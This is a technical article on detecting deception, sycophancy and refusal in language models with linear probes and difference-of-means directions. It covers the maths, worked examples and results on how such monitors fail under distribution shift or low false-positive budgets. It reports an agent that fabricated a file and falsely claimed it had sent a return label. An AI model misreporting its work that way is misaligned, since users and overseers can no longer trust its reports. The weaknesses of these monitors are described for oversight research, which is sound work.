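# Trained linear probes and difference-of-means directions for detecting deception, sycophancy and refusal in language models

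## What is read from the model, and how a detector is scored

A language model is a neural network that processes text through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The layers produce large arrays of intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record. Researchers use these recordings to look for behaviour that the text alone may not reveal, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they would like to hear) and refusal.

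Many of the detectors are a single direction in the space of activations, and the score of a reply is how far its activations lie along that direction. There are two common ways to find the direction. A trained probe is a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, fitted to activations from labelled examples. A difference-of-means direction takes less work to compute. It is the average of the activations from examples that show the behaviour minus the average from examples that don't. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that the published evidence on the two methods comes from different models, behaviours and measures, so one method may appear better only because of those differences.

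### From a reply to a score

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer the model holds one vector per token, typically several thousand numbers long. Most studies take this vector from the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads and adds to. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update for token $t$ at layer $l$ as

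$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of a reply can reflect the whole conversation before it. The MLP term comes from a small network that processes each token separately.

In one of Bajwa and Poesio's training examples, a user who claims to be a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany and asks what the model believes. The reply agrees, although Bishkek is in Kyrgyzstan. Scoring that reply takes five steps.

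1. Run the exchange through the model, here the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and record the activations at one layer. Bajwa and Poesio used layer 19 for sycophancy and layer 12 for deception, in each case the earliest layer at which a difference-of-means direction best separated the training examples.
2. Drop the tokens that should not count. The exchange has 84 tokens, and only the 12 in the reply stay in. For deception this step is essential, because the system prompt (the standing instructions before the conversation) tells the model outright to be honest or deceptive, and a direction that could read it would only have to spot the word.
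3. Pool the remaining tokens into one vector or one score, for example by averaging them or by keeping only the last.
4. Project onto the direction: multiply matching entries and add up the products. With three numbers instead of thousands, the activation (2, −1, 3) on the direction (1, 0, 0.5) scores 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 3.5.
5. Compare the score with a threshold and flag the reply if it lies above.

The choice of pooling method can decide the result. In the sycophancy data, the replies share a template and differ mostly in the final content word, so last-token pooling did best and averaging diluted the signal. For a third behaviour, recognising high-stakes conversations, the evidence runs through the whole text, and the methods that use every token did best. Attention pooling, in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token, was competitive on both.

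The choice of token matters too. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) read the activations for true and false statements at the closing punctuation mark, after finding that swapping activations around that position changed the model's true-or-false answer. Activations at the last word sometimes reflected mainly the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

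Each detector needs its own threshold, set on examples known to lack the behaviour. Logistic regression scores centre on zero, unlike raw difference-of-means projections, and scores can also shift on new data.

### What the studies count as deception, sycophancy and refusal

A direction can only be as specific as the labels used to find it, and labels for deception vary a great deal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use the narrowest definition here in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They want detectors for *strategic* deception, meaning systematic attempts to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. This excludes mistakes and known falsehoods stated without intent to deceive.

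Datasets rarely test for that. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception training set, both examples in a pair contain the same unfinished factual statement ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as"), and only the system prompt makes one deceptive. In one of their test sets, Roleplaying, the context stays fixed and the answer is either honest or false.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) label deception without considering intent. They had nine models carry out tasks in simulated applications and checked each report to the user against the record of what had happened. A report counts as deceptive if it contradicts the record (falsification), omits a material fact the agent already knew (concealment), or is evasive about such a fact (equivocation). For example, one agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original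 filename, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The report would have been classed as "honest" if the agent had admitted the failure.

Truth is another target. Marks and Tegmark study only whether factual statements are true, and explicitly exclude dishonest opinions and wrong answers that a model was instructed to give.

For sycophancy, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, give a definition that a program can check. Let *c* be the user's claim, *y* the model's answer and *y\** the correct answer. Agreement is sycophantic when *y* = *c* but *c* ≠ *y\**, and genuine when all three are the same. They keep only items that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that errors from ignorance are not counted as sycophancy. They label praise of the user ("You are brilliant") separately, whether the claim is right or wrong.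 *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also distinguishes agreement, which is whether the model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how favourably it rates the position, the work or the person.

Studies differ in where they draw the line between deception and sycophancy. *Telling FIBS* (2026) labels a gushing reply to a user who thinks stretching prevents all injuries as deceptive, although the reply flatters the user rather than stating a checkable falsehood. Vennemeyer and colleagues would classify a very similar reply as sycophantic.

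Refusal looks easier to label because models tend to refuse in stock phrases. Zhao and colleagues search replies for strings such as "Sorry, I cannot" and separately label each request as harmful or harmless. Other work labels only the prompt. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) builds its refusal direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, regardless of how the model responded. This is reasonable where harmfulness and refusal nearly coincide, and the three models that Zhao and colleagues tested refused 96% to 100% of one standard set of harmful requests. It fails on harmless requests that a model refuses and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful request past the model's training.

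### From one reply to a disposition

When a detector flags a reply, the flag is evidence of deception in that reply if high scores were more common among deceptive examples than among honest ones. The ratio of the two frequencies measures the strength of that evidence. Saying that the model has a disposition to deceive, flatter or refuse is a stronger claim, because it means the model tends to do so across situations. Smith and colleagues describe several ways a reply can look deceptive without supporting the claim that the model is disposed to deceive.

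A model's false statement may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. The statement may also be role-play. When a benchmark cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent hiding a breach from the President, the model wrote a scene describing its posture and steady gaze, followed by the false assurance. The benchmark labels this dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model was treating the prompt as a fiction exercise. Or the prompt may have changed what the model takes to be true. When the system prompt identified Gemini as Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept to that identity under most questioning. Smith and colleagues interpret this as an altered belief rather than a lie.

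Their remedy is to change what the other party believes or what the model stands to gain, and see whether the behaviour changes as it would if the model were acting strategically. Even a crude version of this test can be informative. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time under a casual framing of the prompt, 5% under a neutral one and 2% under an expert one. Anyone who tested only the casual framing would have concluded that the model was sycophantic in general. A claim about a model's disposition therefore needs scores and behaviour from several such settings, including some that give the model no reason to misbehave. Even that may not be enough to establish strategic deception, since Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers can yet attribute beliefs and goals to language models with much confidence.

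### How much labelling each method needs

Labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to do with fewer of them.

| What the builder supplies | Typical method | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Replies sorted by observed behaviour | Logistic regression, difference of means | The behaviour itself |
| Prompts or roles sorted in advance | Logistic regression, difference of means | The instruction, role or type of request |
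| Each question answered both "yes" and "no" | Contrast-consistent search | None for truth |
| A collection of activations, often paired | Principal component analysis | None in the calculation |

Labels that come from a prompt or role are easy to produce but can be wrong about the behaviour. Mahadik and Skapars, in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), contrast deceptive characters such as a spin doctor with honest ones such as an archivist. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) adds a check to that design, in which a second model grades how fully each reply plays its role and only replies with the top grade are kept. For the deceptive roles, the share of replies that passed ranged from 15% for a Qwen model to 97% for a Gemma model. Without the check, most of the Qwen replies labelled "deceptive" would not have fully played the role. The check does reintroduce some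 supervision, because the labelled set now depends on the second model's grades.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents contrast-consistent search, which trains a linear probe without labels by making its probabilities for opposite answers consistent. For each yes-or-no question, the researcher writes both answers and records an activation for each. Subtracting the average "yes" activation from the "yes" group, and likewise for "no", removes most of the difference caused by wording. The probe then assigns the two versions probabilities of being true, *p⁺* and *p⁻*. Training minimises [*p⁺* − (1 − *p⁻*)]², which pushes the two to add up to 1, plus min(*p⁺*, *p⁻*)², which prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to both. Across five models, this method reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly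 and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

That objective does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations on the test set and kept the better one, so their evaluation involved a little supervision. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raises the more serious concern that, once the wording difference is removed, the most prominent remaining feature may not be the model's knowledge.

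Principal component analysis has the same problem. It finds the axis along which the data vary most. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues apply it to differences between paired activations and use the top axis as the direction. They report that this works well when the two members of a pair differ only in the target concept. Constructing such pairs requires knowledge of the concept. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the top two components separated true from false statements in the larger models, on datasets with little other variation. In the smallest model, statements comparing numbers grouped instead by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty".

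A method is supervised if it uses labelled examples, whether or not it trains a classifier. An ordinary difference of means involves no fitting, but somebody has to decide which examples belong in which average, so *Representation Engineering* lists it beside linear probing as a supervised method. Contrast-consistent search is unsupervised because it trains its classifier without truth labels.

### AUROC and the cost of false alarms

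Since thresholds don't carry over, most studies report AUROC, which doesn't require one. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means negatives tend to score above positives.

A monitor in use does need a threshold, though, and a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive replies when few false positives are allowed. Suppose a detector scores 100 honest replies and 10 deceptive ones. Two deceptive replies score highest, followed by four honest replies, the other eight deceptive replies, and the remaining 96 honest ones. Of the 1,000 possible honest–deceptive pairs, only 8 × 4 = 32 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.968. At a false-positive rate of 1%, which allows one honest reply to be flagged, the detector catches only 2 of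 the 10 deceptive replies, while at 4% it catches all 10.

Zhang and colleagues found nearly this pattern. They replayed agents' transcripts through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a logistic regression probe on its activations, not on those of the agents that wrote the transcripts. For falsification, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 positive and 295 negative transcripts. It detected 7 of the 37 positives (18.9%) at a 1% false-positive rate, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%.

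Even the 1% false-positive rate is lenient, because it applies to each neutral turn and the benchmark's transcripts average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, about 15% of honest transcripts of that length would contain at least one. A low false-positive rate matters because the behaviour may be rare. With 10,000 honest replies and 10 deceptive ones, a detector that catches 20% of the deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate raises 2 true alarms and about 100 false ones.

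### Why transfer matters more than held-out accuracy

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out examples from the same dataset, which share the training examples' template and contain the same shortcuts. Marks and Tegmark deliberately trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, with no reference to truth. These probes were accurate on statements translating Spanish words, where likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95. They did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where true statements tend to be less likely than false ones. Testing on the translations alone would have made the probes look like truth detectors.

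Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples. On a new dataset that also defines deception through the system prompt, four of the five scored above 0.95. On Roleplaying, where the answer itself differs, the best probe scored 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio note that some of that drop may come from model size, since an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on the same dataset.

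Probes can also fail on large models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but one trained on a particular form of lying scored about 0.28 on five other types of truth, which means it ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

A pooled test set can hide this kind of failure. The lie detectors in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had overall scores of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Nearly all the deceptive replies in the test data came from models instructed to deceive. Only 271 of 2,979 for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger arose without instruction. On these uninstructed replies, the kind a monitor would mostly be used to find, the scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.72.

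## How the two methods compute a direction

Both methods compute a direction from labeled activations from one layer. A difference of means uses only the average activation for each label, so it ignores how examples with the same label vary. Training a probe tilts the direction to cancel much of that variation, which helps when new data vary in the same way and can hurt when they don't.

### The formulas

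With $\mu_1$ as the average activation of the examples that show the behaviour and $\mu_0$ as that of the others, the difference of means is

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The difference-of-means method has no settings to tune. Bajwa and Poesio point out that on matched pairs, subtracting the means cancels whatever the two examples in each pair share.

Linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from 1936, corrects the same vector for the spread within each class:

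$$w_{\mathrm{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together after each class's mean is subtracted from its activations. Multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of $\Sigma$ lowers the weight on directions in which activations of the same class vary widely and raises it on directions in which they vary little. The resulting direction maximizes the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. Marks and Tegmark describe an equivalent procedure that rescales the activation space until the within-class spread is the same in every direction, then projects activations onto the difference of means in the rescaled space.

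Logistic regression has no closed formula. It converts a score into a probability, and an optimiser searches for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for examples that show the behaviour and −1 for the rest. The first term is large for examples on the wrong side of the boundary and small for those far out on the right side. The second is a penalty, known as L2 regularization, that keeps the weights small, and the researcher chooses its strength $\lambda$. Bajwa and Poesio used $\lambda = 10$, following a 2025 deception-probe study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. That number means little on its own. Its effect depends on the scale of the activations, and on whether the software sums the loss over examples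 or averages it.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Marks and Tegmark sketch a situation in which logistic regression misses the direction that represents truth. A second feature varies independently of truth, but its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. The illustration below puts invented numbers on that situation, with deception as the label. Every activation has two coordinates and is the sum of three parts:

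$$x = y\,(1,\,0) + f\,(0.6,\,0.8) + \text{noise}$$

The label $y$ is +1 for deceptive replies and −1 for honest ones, and there are equal numbers of each. The nuisance feature $f$ could be the formality of the text. It is unrelated to the label and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 4. The remaining noise is also normally distributed, with variance 0.25 in each dimension.

1. Take the difference of means. The nuisance and the noise average out within each class, which leaves $\mu_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mu_0 = (-1, 0)$ and $\Delta\mu = (2, 0)$. This is exactly the direction of the label.

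2. Compute the within-class covariance. The nuisance contributes 4 times the products of 0.6 and 0.8, and the noise adds 0.25 on the diagonal:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.69 & 1.92 \\ 1.92 & 2.81 \end{pmatrix}$$

3. Multiply by the inverse. $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ is about (5.29, −3.61), or (0.826, −0.564) at unit length. The second coordinate carries no information about the label, yet it gets a substantial negative weight. It reveals how large the nuisance is in each example, so subtracting some of it cleans up the first coordinate.

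4. Score the difference of means. Along (1, 0) the class averages lie 2 apart and the scores within a class have variance 1.69, a standard deviation of 1.3. The separation, written $d'$, is 2/1.3 = 1.54. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 0.86.

5. Score the trained direction. The averages now lie only 1.65 apart. But the direction's overlap with the nuisance is 0.6 × 0.826 − 0.8 × 0.564 = 0.044, so the nuisance adds just 4 × 0.044² = 0.008 to the variance. The standard deviation drops to 0.51, $d'$ rises to 3.25 and AUROC to 0.99.

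Suppose the nuisance in new data points along (0.6, −0.8) and nothing else has changed. The difference of means still overlaps with it by 0.6, so its AUROC stays at 0.86. For the trained direction, the negative weight that removed the nuisance in training now amplifies it, because the two products add instead of cancelling. The overlap is 0.947, the variance rises to 3.84, $d'$ falls to 0.84 and AUROC falls to about 0.72.

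The difference of means recovered the label direction here because the nuisance was independent of the label. If the nuisance had been correlated with the label, the class averages would have differed along it too.

### Which direction logistic regression finds

The "trained direction" in the example came from the discriminant formula. Logistic regression may give a different direction, depending on the amount of data and the strength of the penalty.

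With unlimited data, normal distributions and the same covariance in both classes, it does. The log-odds that an activation belongs to the behaviour class are then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_0)-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_1)+\text{const} = \Delta\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}x+\text{const}$$

because the terms that are quadratic in $x$ cancel. Logistic regression fits a linear function to the log-odds, so it recovers $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ up to scale. Marks and Tegmark prove the same result by rescaling the space. If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms remain, the best boundary is curved, and no single direction is optimal.

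A real training set may have only a few hundred examples, many fewer than an activation has coordinates. As *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) explains, when dimensions far outnumber examples, some direction almost certainly separates the training data perfectly. Without a penalty, the loss then has no minimum, since doubling the weights of a separating direction always lowers it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction still converges to the maximum-margin separator, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the closest training examples. As the weights grow, the loss from examples far from the boundary vanishes much faster than the loss from those near it, so the nearest examples end up determining the direction. Convergence is very slow,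 and a probe that stops training early will not have reached this limit.

A very strong penalty leads back to the difference of means. When $\lambda$ is large, the weights shrink towards zero and, as Xie (2019) notes, only their direction still matters for classification. Near zero, each example pulls on the weights with the same force, whether it is easy or hard. With equally many examples in each class, setting the gradient to zero gives

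$$w \approx \frac{1}{2\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i = \frac{\Delta\mu}{4\lambda}$$

The direction is the same when the classes differ in size, if the penalty does not apply to the constant $b$. A similar result holds for ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) found that heavily penalised ridge classifiers performed the same as averaging the labelled examples in one family of simulated data.

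This limit can even be the best choice. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that the best ridge penalty is infinite for two normally distributed clouds of equal size, but finite for clouds of unequal size. Unlike language-model activations, these clouds have the same spread in every direction, so the difference of means is already the discriminant direction, and anything a classifier learns about covariance from a limited sample is noise.

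Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured what the covariance correction contributes in real models. With fewer examples than dimensions, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so they added a constant $c$ to its diagonal:

$$w_c \propto (\Sigma + cI)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A very large $c$ gives the difference of means, and a smaller $c$ corrects more for the within-class covariance. The values of $c$ were expressed in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension, because the same raw value has different effects in different models. $\tau$ was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. At $c = \tau$, the measured covariance gets the same weight as one with equal variance in every direction. As $c$ approaches zero, the direction keeps only the part of $\Delta\mu$ along which the training examples of a class don't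 vary. With so few examples, such directions always exist, and they depend as much on which examples were sampled as on the model.

In all three models tested, AUROC on held-out examples peaked at 0.96 to 0.98 near $c = \tau$, both for true and false answers and for positive and negative reviews. The plain difference of means scored 0.60 to 0.89. The held-out examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so this comparison corresponds to the first row of the table below. The table applies the same formula to the two-dimensional illustration, where $\tau$ is 2.25.

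| Nuisance in the test data | Difference of means | Partial correction ($c = \tau$) | Full discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Same direction, variance 12 instead of 4 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Absent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Direction changed to (0.6, −0.8) | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The difference of means is therefore not always the safer choice for transfer. The trained direction is far more accurate when new data contain more of the same nuisance, and it loses almost no accuracy when the nuisance disappears. It does badly when the nuisance changes direction. Correcting only partially for the nuisance reduces that loss but lowers accuracy somewhat on familiar data.

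The angle between the two directions varies a lot in practice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the logistic regression and difference-of-means directions were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, the cosine was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. Sadeghi and Becker's corrected directions for truthfulness and sentiment were much further from the difference of means, with cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 when the correction was strong. A high cosine doesn't guarantee similar detection. The two directions in the illustration have a cosine of 0.83, yet their AUROCs differ by 0.13 on familiar data.

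### What standardizing the activations changes

Before fitting a probe, many pipelines standardize activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This does not change how the full discriminant and unpenalized logistic regression with unlimited data rank examples, because the weights adjust to undo the rescaling.

Standardizing each coordinate changes the difference-of-means direction. If the class means differ by 2 in a coordinate with standard deviation 10, and by 1 in a coordinate with standard deviation 1, the raw difference of means is (2, 1), which gives the noisier coordinate more weight. After standardizing, the difference is (0.2, 1). Applying that direction to raw activations requires dividing each weight by the standard deviation again, which gives (0.02, 1). Standardizing thus divides each entry of $\Delta\mu$ by that coordinate's variance.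 This does part of what the discriminant does, but it ignores how the coordinates vary together. In the two-dimensional illustration, the direction and its AUROC of 0.86 would stay the same because $\Delta\mu$ has only one nonzero entry.

Standardizing the activations also changes a penalized probe. On raw activations, a coordinate with a small spread needs a large weight to have much influence, and the penalty discourages large weights. Standardizing removes this disadvantage by giving every coordinate the same spread. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction then approaches the difference of means of the standardized activations rather than the raw ones.

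Bajwa and Poesio standardize activations as part of their logistic regression, but their formula for the difference of means doesn't include this step. Some of the difference in performance between two detectors built this way could therefore come from the scaling. A fairer test would also include a difference of means computed on standardized activations.

### Marks and Tegmark's comparison

Much of the interest in comparing the two methods comes from Marks and Tegmark's study of true and false statements. They examined whether a direction found on one topic would work on others, and whether moving activations along it would change what the model treats as true.

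They worked with Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their own datasets use fixed templates, which state that a city is in a country, a Spanish word has an English meaning, or one number is larger than another. Other sets negate these statements or join two of them with "and" or "or". To check the results on messier text, they adapted three existing collections of factual claims, some of them ambiguous.

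They trained logistic regression and difference-of-means probes on five collections: city statements, city statements with their negations, "larger than" statements, "larger than" with "smaller than" statements, and the text labelled as likely or unlikely rather than true or false. Where the data contained statements with their opposites, they also trained contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels. They trained each probe on 80% of its data and tested it on the remaining 20% and on all the other true-or-false datasets. They applied the covariance correction to the difference of means on held-out examples from the probe's own training set, because the spread there was known, but used plain $\Delta\mu$ on every other dataset. Only the transfer results therefore compare an uncorrected difference of means with logistic regression.

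Model size mattered more for transfer than the method did. The difference of means did worse than the alternatives in the 7-billion-parameter model, but about as well in the two larger models. In those larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with every method. Adding opposite statements to the training data improved transfer for both cities and numbers. However, in the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference of means trained on city statements and their negations transferred poorly, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

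The two methods gave different results when Marks and Tegmark used the directions to change the model's answers. They showed the model a few Spanish translations, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a new one to judge. While the model processed the new statement, they added the direction to its activations at the end of the statement, or subtracted it. None of the directions had been computed from Spanish translations. They measured the shift in the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

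| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
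| | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely or unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Marks and Tegmark report that the difference of means had the larger effect in 7 of 8 conditions. It also had the larger effect in 14 of the table's 16 comparisons with truth-trained probes, which is the same ratio. Both exceptions are in the 70-billion-parameter model, when turning true into false. The advantage is much larger in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the effect averaged over the truth-trained rows is 0.72 for the difference of means and 0.24 for logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the averages are 0.825 and 0.785. All the probes classified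 the translations about equally well, so detection accuracy would not have revealed the gap in the smaller model.

The last row of the table gives one reason for caution about what this gap means. A difference of means built from text that was merely likely or unlikely moved the 13-billion-parameter model's answers by 0.70 and 0.54, more than any truth-trained logistic probe did in that model. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because likelihood and truth almost coincide for the translations. If so, a large effect on this test set is only weak evidence that a direction represents truth in particular.

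The length of the push may also explain some of logistic regression's weaker effect. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same score on that direction's probe as the average true statement. The push along the difference of means is therefore as long as the distance between the two averages, and a push along any other direction is shorter. In the two-dimensional illustration, the push along the difference of means has length 2 and moves the honest average from (−1, 0) to the deceptive average at (1, 0). The push along the trained direction has length 1.65 and ends at (0.36, −0.93). The trained probe gives both endpoints the same score, but only (1, 0) resembles a typical deceptive reply.

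### Why the best separating direction may not be the one the model uses

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) described this problem earlier, in brain imaging. Its simplest example has two sensors. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first isolates the signal perfectly, so the best classifier gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1. Anyone who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that both sensors pick up the signal. In another example, the best classifier gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the uninformative channel 0.04, and the weighted combination 0.92.

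Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter and use the term pattern for how a signal appears in the data. Multiplying a filter by the overall covariance of the data converts it into a pattern. Sadeghi and Becker apply this to activations and show that the pattern for the discriminant direction is always proportional to $\Delta\mu$. In the two-dimensional illustration, the overall covariance is $\Sigma$ with 1 added to its first entry to account for the variation in the label. Multiplying it by the filter (0.826, −0.564) gives (1.14, 0), which points in the direction of the label.

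The difference matters for steering, which means changing a model's activations to alter its behaviour. In the illustration, adding $\Delta\mu$ changes the label and leaves the nuisance unchanged. Moving a distance of 1 along the trained direction is equivalent to moving 1.25 along the label direction and −0.71 along the nuisance direction, so a researcher using it to make a reply more deceptive would also change the reply's formality.

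Projecting out $\Delta\mu$ makes the class averages equal. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues (2023) showing that no linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess. In the illustration, deleting the first coordinate leaves only nuisance and noise. Deleting the trained direction instead leaves the averages 1.13 apart along the remaining axis, and a new probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.65.

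None of this proves that the model itself uses $\Delta\mu$. Later layers could cancel the nuisance with a filter of their own. If one of them read the label along the trained direction, a push of a given length would have the most effect in that direction. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between models and concepts.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each intervention disturbed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, and compared directions at equal disturbance. For truthfulness, the direction at $c = \tau$, which was close to the best for detection, shifted the model's preference for the true answer by only 21% to 64% as much as $\Delta\mu$ did. The angle between the directions explains most of this gap. The direction's cosine with $\Delta\mu$ was only 0.25 to 0.46, so a push along it had a small component along $\Delta\mu$.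 At equal disturbance, they could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along it as along $\Delta\mu$, which was too little to make up the difference.

Across ten layers, three models and two concepts, the best steering direction was at least as close to $\Delta\mu$ as the best detection direction was in 59 of 60 cases. But $\Delta\mu$ did not always steer best. For sentiment, a partly corrected direction steered 27% to 56% better than $\Delta\mu$, although this advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the same texts were used for detection and steering. For truthfulness in Gemma, using the same texts had the opposite effect, and the direction at $c = \tau$ steered 1.3 times as strongly as $\Delta\mu$.

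Most later steering comparisons on these behaviours also measure something other than detection. A monitor only has to score deceptive replies above honest ones, so a weak steering effect is no reason to reject a trained probe for that job. The difference of means can also steer strongly without being a good detector. In Sadeghi and Becker's Gemma experiments and others like them, $\Delta\mu$ could change the model's answers and still rank held-out examples far less accurately than the corrected direction did.

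## How many examples each method needs

The covariance correction that made Sadeghi and Becker's detectors more accurate has to be estimated from the same labelled examples as the class averages, but it needs far more examples to estimate well. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so a difference of means requires estimating 4,096 numbers, while the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 100 examples per class, the estimated matrix has a rank of at most 198, so the examples within each class appear not to vary in at least 3,898 directions.

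When the training set is this small, infinitely many directions separate it perfectly, and this would be true even if the labels were random. A trained probe's perfect accuracy on the training set is therefore no evidence that it detects deception.

Many published directions come from samples of about this size. For refusal, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* used 450 prompts per class, while *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) typically used 32 prompts from one category of refusal and 32 benign ones.

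### What statistical theory predicts

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, which treats the coordinates as independent within each class. For continuous data, the naive Bayes direction is nearly the difference of means on standardized activations.

With unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes. But to get close to its own best accuracy, logistic regression may need a number of examples proportional to the number of coordinates $p$, while naive Bayes can do so with a number proportional to $\log p$. Naive Bayes can need so few because it estimates the average of each coordinate in each class separately. If the coordinates are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the chance that an average over $m$ examples is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$. There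 are $2p$ averages, so the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most $4p\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$. Doubling the number of coordinates therefore requires only $\ln 2/(2\varepsilon^2)$ more examples per class to keep this bound the same, or about 35 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

A classifier can be inaccurate even when each average is accurate, because its score adds up small errors from thousands of coordinates. Ng and Jordan address this by assuming that the label shifts a fixed fraction of the coordinates by at least a fixed amount. As the number of coordinates increases, the true score then grows as fast as the accumulated error.

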